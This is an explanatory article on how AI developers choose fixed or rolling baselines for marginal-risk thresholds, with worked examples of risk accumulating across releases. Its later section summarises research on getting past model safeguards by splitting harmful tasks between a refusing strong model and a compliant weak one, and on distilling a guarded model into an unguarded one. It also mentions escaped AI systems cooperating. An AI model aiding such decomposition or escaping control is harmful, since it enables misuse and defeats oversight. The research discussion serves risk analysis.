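# Fixed historical and rolling baselines for judging successive AI model releases

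## What do "marginal risk" and "baseline" mean?

Companies that develop large AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Under most of these policies, the company estimates how much danger a new model adds to a world that already contains textbooks, search engines and other AI models. The added danger is the model's marginal risk, and that existing world is the baseline. Because new models appear every few months, the company also has to decide whether the baseline stays fixed at one date or moves forward with each release.

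In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two assessments made before release. The first tested whether malicious users could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability in biology and chemistry as giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short of High even after the company retrained it with its own advanced methods.

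OpenAI then ran its biology tests on open-weight models that other developers had already released. On most of the tests, at least one of those models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

The two comparisons agreed, but they could have differed. A model could give novices real help beyond the tools of 2021 but come out a month after a rival's model that offers the same help. It would cross the threshold for strong protection when compared with the 2021 tools, but add almost nothing when compared with the rival's model.

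### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total level of risk, whatever its source. Regulators in industries with long accident records often set numerical limits on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. The American aviation standard is that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An inspector can apply these limits to a single aircraft or plant without comparing it with anything else.

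Marginal risk is a difference. If R stands for the expected harm in a given world (the likelihood of each harmful event times its severity, added up), then:

marginal risk of a model = R(baseline plus the model) − R(baseline)

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, so one model can have a different marginal risk for each baseline. A fixed baseline stays at one date. A rolling baseline moves forward at each new release to include the models already available. A developer using a rolling baseline can measure the marginal risk of every release correctly without ever calculating the cumulative added risk, which is the sum of the increases from all releases since a fixed date.

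### How the estimates become decisions

Developers act on these estimates through thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as refusals, filters, access limits and protection of the model's weights against theft. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that its members' policies typically work in two steps. First, the developer checks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. If it does, the developer decides whether the model is safe enough to release, or to train further, once the safeguards are in place. Developers can use a baseline at either step, and can use different baselines for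 each. Anthropic, for instance, measured capability against a 2023 baseline but kept the option of considering its rivals when setting safeguards.

Most of these thresholds concern capability, which Ziosi and colleagues point out is only a stand-in for risk. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

For misuse, evaluators often measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than a comparison group does without it. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study with 100 participants, half of them biology experts with PhDs. The study tested whether a model gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did, so the internet was the baseline. An improvement over that baseline would have indicated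 added risk.

### Why developers measure the difference

Absolute risk would be the more natural thing to limit if anyone could estimate it reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats direct limits on risk as more principled than limits on capability but harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. One of its examples is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Even this rule limits an increase, so applying it still requires a baseline.

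AI developers mostly have to ask experts to estimate risks because the catastrophes in question are rare or have never happened, whereas nuclear engineers can often use the historical failure rates of components. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the outcomes depend heavily on context. They argue that comparing risks can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

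Suppose, as a simplification, that expected deaths from biological attacks equal the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths per success. Nobody knows the number of attempts or the deaths per success with any confidence, but an uplift study can give some idea of how a model changes the chance of success. If the model doubles that chance and changes nothing else, it doubles expected deaths, whatever the other two figures are.

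Marginal risk is a difference between two amounts of risk, so knowing that a model doubles a risk isn't enough to calculate it. Doubling a very rare harm adds much less than doubling a common one, so the developer still has to estimate the baseline risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk in a world without language models, and then estimates what language models add. Loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, has no such baseline, so its marginal risk relative to a world without AI is simply its absolute risk.

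The preference for comparisons extends well beyond catastrophes. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Australia's national science agency, compares a new AI system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to score each one separately are often delayed, expensive or impossible to get.

### The possible baselines

Developers and evaluators have used at least six baselines, and they often combine them:

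- Human performance. Evaluators compare the model's results with those of people doing the same task. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on such comparisons, argue that researchers need to run them more rigorously and report them more openly.
- Existing tools without AI, which in practice usually means an internet search. This baseline has become harder to hold still, since a person with an ordinary internet connection now also has chatbots unless the organisers of the study forbid them.
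- The state of the world in a past year, such as 2021 or 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against an earlier version in 2024.
- A competitor's model. Here the developer has to judge a product, and a set of safeguards, that it cannot fully inspect.
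- The best open-weight model. Since nobody can withdraw such a model, it permanently raises what is available to everyone, including people with bad intentions.

A baseline set by a previous model, a competitor's model or the best open-weight model normally rolls forward, sometimes quickly, because each new release replaces the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment of AI risks, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A developer who compares each release only with open-weight models therefore uses a baseline that trails the most advanced models by months.

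### Where the debate came from

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a debate about whether developers should release model weights. Researchers had shown in early studies that open-weight models could write phishing emails or give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and some people concluded that the weights should stay private. An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) focused instead on how much risk open models add to that from closed models or older technologies such as search engines.

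*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the accuracy alone is not evidence of added risk.

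The team applied the procedure to seven studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged each of the six insufficient by itself to show added risk, but did not call them wrong. They also analyzed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had long had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, after which people with no photo-editing skills could use it.

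Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, including closed models and "other relevant reference points". Their main concern was how to release a model, and a closed model is a sensible baseline for that decision. Developers later applied the same subtraction to a long series of releases, where the baseline is mostly earlier products from the same industry. The procedure does not add up the increases in risk across the series.

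The idea still spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), an expert assessment, recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. Within months, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) conceded that comparing a new language model with other available models could be useful, but called it a "slippery slope" for a developer to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also cautioned that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one.

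In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described a choice between "static historical standards" and marginal risk assessment. A static standard, such as one fixed in 2023, is consistent and easy to check. The Forum objected that it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals were less careful, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal assessment adjusts to such changes, but it allows what the Forum called "risk creep", where total risk grows through steps that are each too small to trigger a threshold. It also lets one irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone else.

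The Forum's labels are a little misleading. A comparison with 2023 also measures a difference from a baseline, so it is a marginal assessment too. The difference between the two approaches is whether the baseline moves.

Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper also cited as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*. The pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems. The post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rolls forward as developers release more of them. Alaga and Chen warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They also reviewed developers' policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

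### A fixed baseline can already contain AI

Alaga and Chen's example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only "2023-level technology". But capable chatbots were already in wide use by 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Meta's LLaMA weights became widely available. Williams and colleagues describe the same baseline as a world with the models available in 2023. A 2023 baseline is fixed, but only an earlier one, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, is strictly pre-AI.

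The choice between a 2021 and a 2023 baseline matters more for some harms than for others. It may matter little for biological weapons, because two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet. It matters a great deal for sexual images made without consent. People were already using open image models to make these in large numbers by 2023, so a 2023 baseline includes that harm, while a 2021 baseline counts it as added by AI.

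Fixed baselines with later dates include still more technology. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is an independent evaluator's template for developers whose models are not among the most advanced. It suggests the frontier of general capabilities in early 2024 as the baseline, which is fixed even though it consists of AI models.

Developers have not since settled on a common baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most safety frameworks compare new models with what is already available, including other AI systems, and that many do this instead of using a human or non-AI baseline. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own last model and competitors' models as baselines in current use, and treated the lack of a shared one as an unsolved problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management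 Framework* (2026) reports that in November 2026 most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

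## How can two baselines give opposite verdicts on the same models?

Two evaluators can agree on how much risk every model in a series adds and still disagree about which releases needed stronger safeguards. An evaluator with a fixed baseline subtracts the risk at one past date from the risk today, while one with a rolling baseline subtracts the risk just before the latest release.

### The two tests

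Let R0 be the total risk at the fixed date and Rn the total risk after the nth release since then. Both are absolute risks, such as the chance that a certain kind of disaster happens in a given year. T is the limit, the largest increase the developer will accept without stronger safeguards or a halt. A test "trips" when the increase is larger than T:

fixed test: trips if Rn − R0 > T

rolling test: trips if Rn − R(n−1) > T

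The tests give the same result for the first release, because the release before it is the fixed baseline. From the second release on, their results can differ.

The increases that a rolling test measures always add up to the increase that a fixed test measures. For three releases:

(R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1) + (R3 − R2) = R3 − R0

R1 and R2 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel out, and the same happens with any number of releases. If every step stays within T, the total rise after n releases can be as large as n × T. If T is one percentage point, the total can rise 10 points after ten releases and 50 points after fifty. Nobody fixes the number of releases in advance, so limiting each step doesn't limit the total.

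The same arithmetic appears in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), which covers checks that a new model version performs no worse than the one it replaces. If each check tolerates a small loss, the losses can add up until the current model is far worse than the original. The paper lists three possible remedies: comparing every release with a fixed reference, keeping a running budget for total loss, or setting a target for the whole sequence. For risk, a running budget that counts both rises and falls is the same as the fixed test, because the changes between releases add up to Rn − R0. A budget that counts only rises is stricter.

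A rolling test does control total risk when T is zero, because no release may raise it. Williams and colleagues cite a similar European transport rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI developers' policies are less strict. If a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows the company to lower its own, provided that they stay more protective than the rival's and the overall risk does not "meaningfully" increase. Anthropic's 2025 policy justified a similar step by saying that the company's own contribution to the risk would be "small".

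An outsider can't get a value for T from either word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' policies and scored every developer below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

### Ten releases that each add the same amount

The numbers in this example are invented. At the fixed date, the chance of some serious harm is 1% a year. Ten models then come out one after another, and each raises the yearly chance by 0.3 percentage points. The limit T is 1 percentage point.

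Under the rolling test, each of the ten releases shows a rise of 0.3 points, less than a third of the limit, so all of them pass. Under the fixed test, the first three releases show rises of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points and pass, but release 4 shows a rise of 1.2 points and exceeds the limit. By release 10 the yearly chance of the harm is 4%. The chance of the harm happening at least once in a decade is about 10% at 1% a year and about a third at 4% a year.

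The rolling test measures each model's effect correctly here, because each one adds 0.3 points. If the developer withheld release 7, the yearly chance would stay at 2.8% instead of rising to 3.1%, and the rolling test measures that difference. The fixed test shows a rise of 2.1 points, but 1.8 of those came from earlier releases and would remain without release 7. The rolling result is therefore more useful for judging the effect of one release, while the fixed result shows how much the whole series has raised the chance.

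### When risk compounds

The Frontier Model Forum warned that small increases from many models may "compound". In the example above, the increases only add up. Suppose instead that each release raises the yearly chance by 20% of its current level, so each increase is larger than the last.

| Release | Steady growth: yearly chance | Steady growth: rise since R0 | 20% growth: yearly chance | 20% growth: rise since R0 | 20% growth: rise since last release |
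|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.3 | 1.20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.6 | 1.44% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9 | 1.73% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2.2% | **1.2** | 2.07% | **1.07** | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2.5% | **1.5** | 2.49% | **1.49** | 0.41 |
| 6 | 2.8% | **1.8** | 2.99% | **1.99** | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3.1% | **2.1** | 3.58% | **2.58** | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3.4% | **2.4** | 4.30% | **3.30** | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3.7% | **2.7** | 5.16% | **4.16** | 0.86 |
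| 10 | 4.0% | **3.0** | 6.19% | **5.19** | **1.03** |

Rises are in percentage points, and those above the 1-point limit are in bold. With steady growth, the rise since the last release is always 0.3.

The fixed test again trips at release 4. The rolling test now trips too, but only at release 10, when the yearly chance is about 6.2%.

If each release raises risk by a fraction g of its current level, it adds g × R(n−1), so the rolling test trips once the existing risk is above T ÷ g. With a limit T of 1 percentage point, that threshold is 5% if growth is 20% per release and 10% if growth is 10%. Slower growth therefore lets total risk climb higher before the rolling test trips. The fixed test trips once total risk passes R0 + T, which is 2% here, whatever the growth rate.

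When analysts know only that a model makes an attack some percentage more likely to succeed, they calculate later risks by multiplying R0, so both tests depend on the estimate of R0. If the developer puts R0 at 0.5% instead of 1% and keeps the same 20% growth, the fixed test trips at release 7 instead of release 4, and the rolling test at release 14 instead of release 10. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies split the work among separate assessors. For biological weapons, one group could estimate the added risk in acquiring the agent and another the added risk in releasing it.

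### Percentages and percentage points

The limit in these examples is absolute, measured in percentage points. A developer could set a relative limit instead, for example that no new model may raise the probability of a harm by more than 25% of its current level. Koessler and colleagues advise against relative limits for risks that existed before AI, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks, which kill very few people.

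A rolling baseline works even worse with a relative limit than with an absolute one. In the series with 20% growth, no release ever exceeds a 25% limit, yet after twenty releases the yearly chance is 38%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". Exponential growth eventually exceeds an absolute limit in the rolling test, though late, but it never exceeds a relative limit set above the growth rate.

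The steady series shows the opposite fault. Adding 0.3 points to a 1% chance is a 30% increase, so release 1 exceeds the 25% limit. Release 10 adds the same 0.3 points to a 3.7% chance, an increase of only 8%, so it passes. The same addition becomes a smaller percentage increase as the existing risk grows.

The wording of a limit matters for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues mention a company that accepts a "0.01% increase" in the risk of a malicious actor obtaining a biological weapon. If the existing risk is 1%, this could mean a rise of 0.01 percentage points, to 1.01%, or a proportional rise of 0.01%, to 1.0001%. The first increase is a hundred times larger. Their own example of a limit, on damage from cybercrime, avoids the ambiguity by using percentage points.

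### Release size and timing

With a rolling baseline, the size of each measured increase depends on how much a developer puts into one release. Suppose the developer in the steady series releases all four improvements together at the fourth launch. That launch raises the yearly chance by 1.2 points and fails the rolling test, although four separate launches would each have passed. In both cases the yearly chance ends at 2.2% and the series fails the fixed test.

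*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the reverse point that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of every release by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. In the 20% series, suppose the developer keeps the same overall pace but releases models twice as often, with each one raising risk by about 9.5%. The rolling test then trips at the 27th release, when the yearly chance is 11.7%, instead of at 6.2%. A developer might do this without intending to evade the test, for example because customers want improvements sooner.

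One possible repair is to limit the increase over a period of time instead of per release. The post suggests allowing a certain rate of increase, though its author had not seen anyone propose this for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation sets limits per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. They suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, though some harms, such as the development of a biological weapon, can take longer. With a limit of 1 point a year, the steady series would exceed the limit at its fourth release within any year, however the developer grouped the launches. This would not cap the total increase, however. With only three releases a year, the yearly rise would be 0.9 points and never exceed the limit, yet the yearly chance of harm would rise by 9 points in a decade.

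Another fix is to lower the limit for each release. American regulators of rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. Koessler and colleagues use the case to show that a limit covering a smaller part of the risk should be stricter. If a developer wants ten releases to add no more than 1 point altogether, each should add no more than 0.1 points, and with that limit every release in the steady series would exceed the limit in the rolling test. It is hard to choose how many releases to plan for, because other companies are releasing models too.

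*marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. Each company might pass a test based on its own contribution. Ziosi and colleagues list tracking this kind of accumulation across the industry as an open problem.

The same author acknowledges that adding up the contributions can overstate the total. If two AI systems would each have caused the same catastrophe, the second adds nothing to the harm. Developers also use similar technology, so their systems may all turn out safe or all turn out dangerous. But more developers may mean more competition and risk-taking.

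A commenter on the post worked out an extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to build it has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds 2.9 points. The same assumptions give 72% for a single developer. If the developers arrive one at a time, they add 72, 14.4 and 2.9 points, which sum to the total. But if each compares the world as it is with a world containing only the other two, each estimates that it adds 2.9 points. These estimates sum to less than 9 points, although the total risk is over 89%. The steps of a rolling baseline add up to the total only if everyone counts the releases in the same order.

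### Which earlier models count

So far the rolling baseline has included every earlier release. Developers who compare a new model with a single earlier model can get different answers depending on which one they choose.

Suppose four developers take turns in the steady series, so that the first developer brings out releases 1, 5 and 9. Suppose also that anyone wanting to cause harm uses the most capable model available, so the total risk depends only on the best model released so far. The best open-weight model is always three releases behind. When the first developer prepares release 5, the comparisons are:

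| Baseline for release 5 | Yearly chance in that baseline | Rise, in points | Above the 1-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed date | 1.0% | 1.5 | Yes |
| The developer's own last model (release 1) | 1.3% | 1.2 | Yes |
| The best open-weight model (release 2) | 1.6% | 0.9 | No |
| The best model anywhere (release 4) | 2.2% | 0.3 | No |

Using the best model anywhere as the baseline always gives the smallest rise in capability, because that model is at least as capable as the developer's last model and the best open-weight model. A company that is catching up shows a rise of zero or less, however dangerous its model is, so only a developer at the frontier can trigger a test that uses this baseline.

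When a model is compared with the same developer's previous one, the result depends on how many rivals released models in between. If four developers take turns, each finds a rise of 1.2 points between its own models. If two take turns, each finds a rise of 0.6 points and neither trips the test, although total risk follows the same path. A developer that releases rarely is more likely to trip this test than one that releases often.

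An open-weight baseline lags behind the best models, and a longer lag makes the test stricter. If the lag were four releases instead of three, the rise would be 1.2 points and every model from release 4 on would trip the test. In the 20% series, the test trips at release 5 with a lag of three releases, compared with release 10 when the baseline is the best model anywhere. An open-weight baseline still moves, though, so the total can keep climbing if growth within the lag stays below the limit. A faster open-weight developer would shorten the lag and make everyone else's new models look safer.

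An open-weight baseline can rise but never fall. A baseline made up of closed models would fall if developers shut off access to them.

Koessler and colleagues observe that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors'. If it includes only competitors' systems, a leading developer's increases accumulate until a rival catches up, so for a while the baseline behaves like a fixed one. If a company made all of the first four steady releases while its rivals made no progress, it would trip the test at release 4. If developers also counted models they expect rivals to release soon, the leader's measured increase could shrink almost to zero before any rival had released anything. Koessler and colleagues worry that this could lead every company to behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

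### Small steps are hard to measure

All these examples assume that evaluators know the risk exactly. In practice they work from uplift studies and expert estimates, which have wide margins of error, so a small increase is easy to miss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that evaluators at least identify "substantial" increases, which it defines as anything greater than detectable. Suppose a study can detect only rises of 0.5 points or more. Evaluators using a rolling baseline would detect no increase at any of the ten steady releases, while those using a fixed baseline could detect one at release 2, when the total rise reaches 0.6 points.

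Estimating the total by adding up the steps also accumulates their errors. If each step comes from a separate study with an independent error of typical size s, the sum of ten steps has a typical error of about 3.2 times s, because the error of the sum grows with the square root of the number of studies. A single study comparing release 10 directly with the fixed baseline would have an error of about s, but it may be harder to run because its comparison group has to work with the tools of an earlier year.

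The rule for handling uncertainty also affects the outcome. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes two options: a model passes if the average estimate of uplift is below the threshold, or only if the top of the confidence interval is. Suppose the estimates are right on average and have a margin of 0.5 points on either side. Under the second option, the fixed test trips at release 2, where the estimated rise is 0.6 points and the top of the interval is 1.1. The rolling test still never trips, since the top of its interval is 0.8. With a margin of 0.8 points, the rolling test trips at every release, because 0.3 plus 0.8 is above the limit. The second option therefore leaves developers with imprecise measurements less room to increase uplift, and they can gain more room by running better studies.

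Repeated testing adds another source of error. If each release has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten releases is about 40% when the errors are independent, and could be as high as 50% when they are not. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* describes a standard remedy of setting an error allowance for the whole series and dividing it among the releases in advance. Splitting a 5% allowance equally over ten releases would give each test 0.5%. This controls the chance of a wrong pass, but the increases that each test tolerates can still add up.

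### What happens after the fixed test trips

Once the total rise has passed T, every later release also trips the fixed test unless something such as better defences brings the total back below T. In the steady series, releases 4 to 10 all get the same result, although the yearly chance nearly doubles from 2.2% to 4%. The yes-or-no result no longer helps the developer decide which of these models needs the most protection.

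It can also penalize a harmless model. Suppose that after release 4 a small company releases a translation model that adds no risk. The total is still 1.2 points above the baseline, so the model fails a test based on the whole world's risk. It would pass if developers tested one model at a time, as OpenAI does when it asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021.

However, testing one model at a time can miss the total risk. When the danger is misuse and attackers choose the most capable model, the newest model's uplift over the 2021 tools is a reasonable guide to the total risk AI has added, but it is not when each model brings a separate danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and note that a second such model could double the probability. If ten models each had an independent 0.3% chance, each would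 be well within the 1-point limit when compared with a world without AI, but the chance that at least one caused a loss of control would be almost 3%. A fixed baseline captures this total only if evaluators include all the models in the comparison.

Adding thresholds above the first would restore some of the lost information. According to Koessler and colleagues, many industries use two. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and an activity whose risk is below the lower one can go ahead without further measures. Between the two, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle comes from British workplace safety law of 1974. Critics have called it vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

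With thresholds at 1 and 2.5 points, releases 1 to 3 in the steady series could go ahead as they are, releases 4 to 8 would need stronger safeguards, and releases 9 and 10 would have to stop unless the developer could reduce the risk. The developer has to set the upper threshold before its models reach it because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable.

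## When does a model no better than its rivals add no risk?

Suppose a company has finished a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. A rolling baseline includes the rival's model, so the company's model appears to add no risk. The company has to decide whether strong safeguards are still worth having.

### The argument for matching a rival

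The case for doing without them rests on four claims:

- The company controls its own release but not its rival's.
- Anyone who wants to cause harm can already use the rival's model.
- An attacker whom the company refuses will go to the rival and get the same help.
- Strong safeguards cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate customers by mistake.

If all four are true, the safeguards have downsides and prevent almost no harm. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI makes a version of this argument, saying that a rival's poorly guarded model would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

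Anthropic applies similar reasoning to halting development. It used to promise safeguards that would bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps some safeguards unconditionally but turns the most demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

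Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, defends the change in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). A pause by one company might still do good if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky doubts that it would. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections against help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a lone pause would probably look like a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone may sometimes be the best option, but thinks a company shouldn't promise it in advance.

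This reasoning covers only whether one company's decision changes the risk. The level of risk can be unacceptable even when the decision doesn't change it.

### Will attackers go to the rival instead?

In their brief, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without increasing misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as "questionable" and the third as "unlikely".

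A company at the frontier may not have an equally capable rival to cite, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but the gap can be much smaller on a particular test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology. Scores this close are good evidence of similar ability on that test, but little evidence about work the test leaves out.

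Attackers may also not know which model would help them most, because information about dangerous capabilities is often private. They may use the best-known product instead. If the company behind that product lowers its safeguards because an obscure rival is more dangerous, it helps people who would never have found the rival. Publicly explaining the decision could also lead attackers to the rival.

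Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be relatively hard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and technical skill, so well-resourced attackers have the most to gain from them. A novice who can use a chat app may not be able to use one of these models.

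Removing a model's safeguards can add risk even if most of the people they block would switch to a rival's model. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a company's model, and each would have the same chance of success with the rival's. If the safeguards work and 90 people switch, removing the safeguards raises the number of assisted attempts from 90 to 100, an 11% increase. If only 50 would switch, removing the safeguards doubles the number. To keep the increase below 1%, more than 99% would have to switch.

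The form of the rival's release matters too. A developer that releases an open-weight model because a closed rival scores the same is adding something new, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and they will remain available even if the rival withdraws its model.

### Models that help each other

The most direct evidence is against the condition that attackers gain nothing from using two models together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that mostly complied. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is plainly harmful. An attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, without having to bypass the strong model's safeguards.

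In one test, the models had to write programs that worked correctly but contained a deliberate security flaw. The 300 tasks paired each of 100 programming questions with three possible flaws. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The team also had each model try the tasks alone, in one step and in two, to check that any gain came from combining models and not just from splitting up the work.

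Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2% of the time in one step and about 3% in two. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Some pairs gained less. Mistral's Mixtral succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus, and Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner. Combining models also produced large gains in three other tasks, which involved explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

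One AI model wrote the programming questions and another graded the answers, and newer systems have long since surpassed every model tested. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's risk. The jump from almost nothing to 43% is harder to attribute to these limitations, and success generally rose with the quality of both the strong and the weak model.

This is a problem for a rolling baseline. If Opus is the best model available, Llama 2 70B looks harmless beside it because it is less capable. But if only Opus were available, adding Llama would raise the success rate on these tasks from zero to 43%, and if only Llama were available, adding Opus would raise it from about 3% to 43%, even though Opus refuses every harmful request. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a well-behaved model could have a large marginal risk.

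Two identical models would give an attacker no such advantage, because the gain comes from differences in their strengths. A company that cites a rival's equal model to argue that its own adds no risk would therefore need to show that the two have the same strengths and weaknesses, as well as similar average scores.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a related danger, in which attackers train an unguarded model on harmless answers from a guarded one. It reports that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on attacks against a company's own models and don't mention protections against harmful combinations of models.

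### Harms that don't need an attacker

A more dangerous model elsewhere does not protect people who get bad health advice from a chatbot, because they weren't looking for the most dangerous one. Williams and colleagues list such accidents, assistance with suicide attempts, and damage to users' mental health among the harms that probably grow with the number of people exposed.

Suppose two companies each have 10 million chatbot users. A chatbot with weak safeguards gives dangerous health advice to one user in 10,000 each year, and one with strong safeguards does so to one in 100,000. If one company has weak safeguards and the other has strong ones, 1,100 people a year get dangerous advice. If the company with strong safeguards then lowers them to match its rival's, the number rises to 2,000.

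If a new chatbot only takes users from an existing one, the total number of accidents stays the same when the two are equally bad and falls when the new one is better. So a developer claiming that its release adds no accidents needs to know whether its users would otherwise have used a rival's model or none at all.

The risk of losing control depends more on the number of systems than on the number of users, because each extra system brings its own chance of escaping. A second system adds little risk if it is so similar to the first that both would fail in the same circumstances. But a second system could also more than double the risk if escaped systems exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's behaviour, as Williams and colleagues suggest they might.

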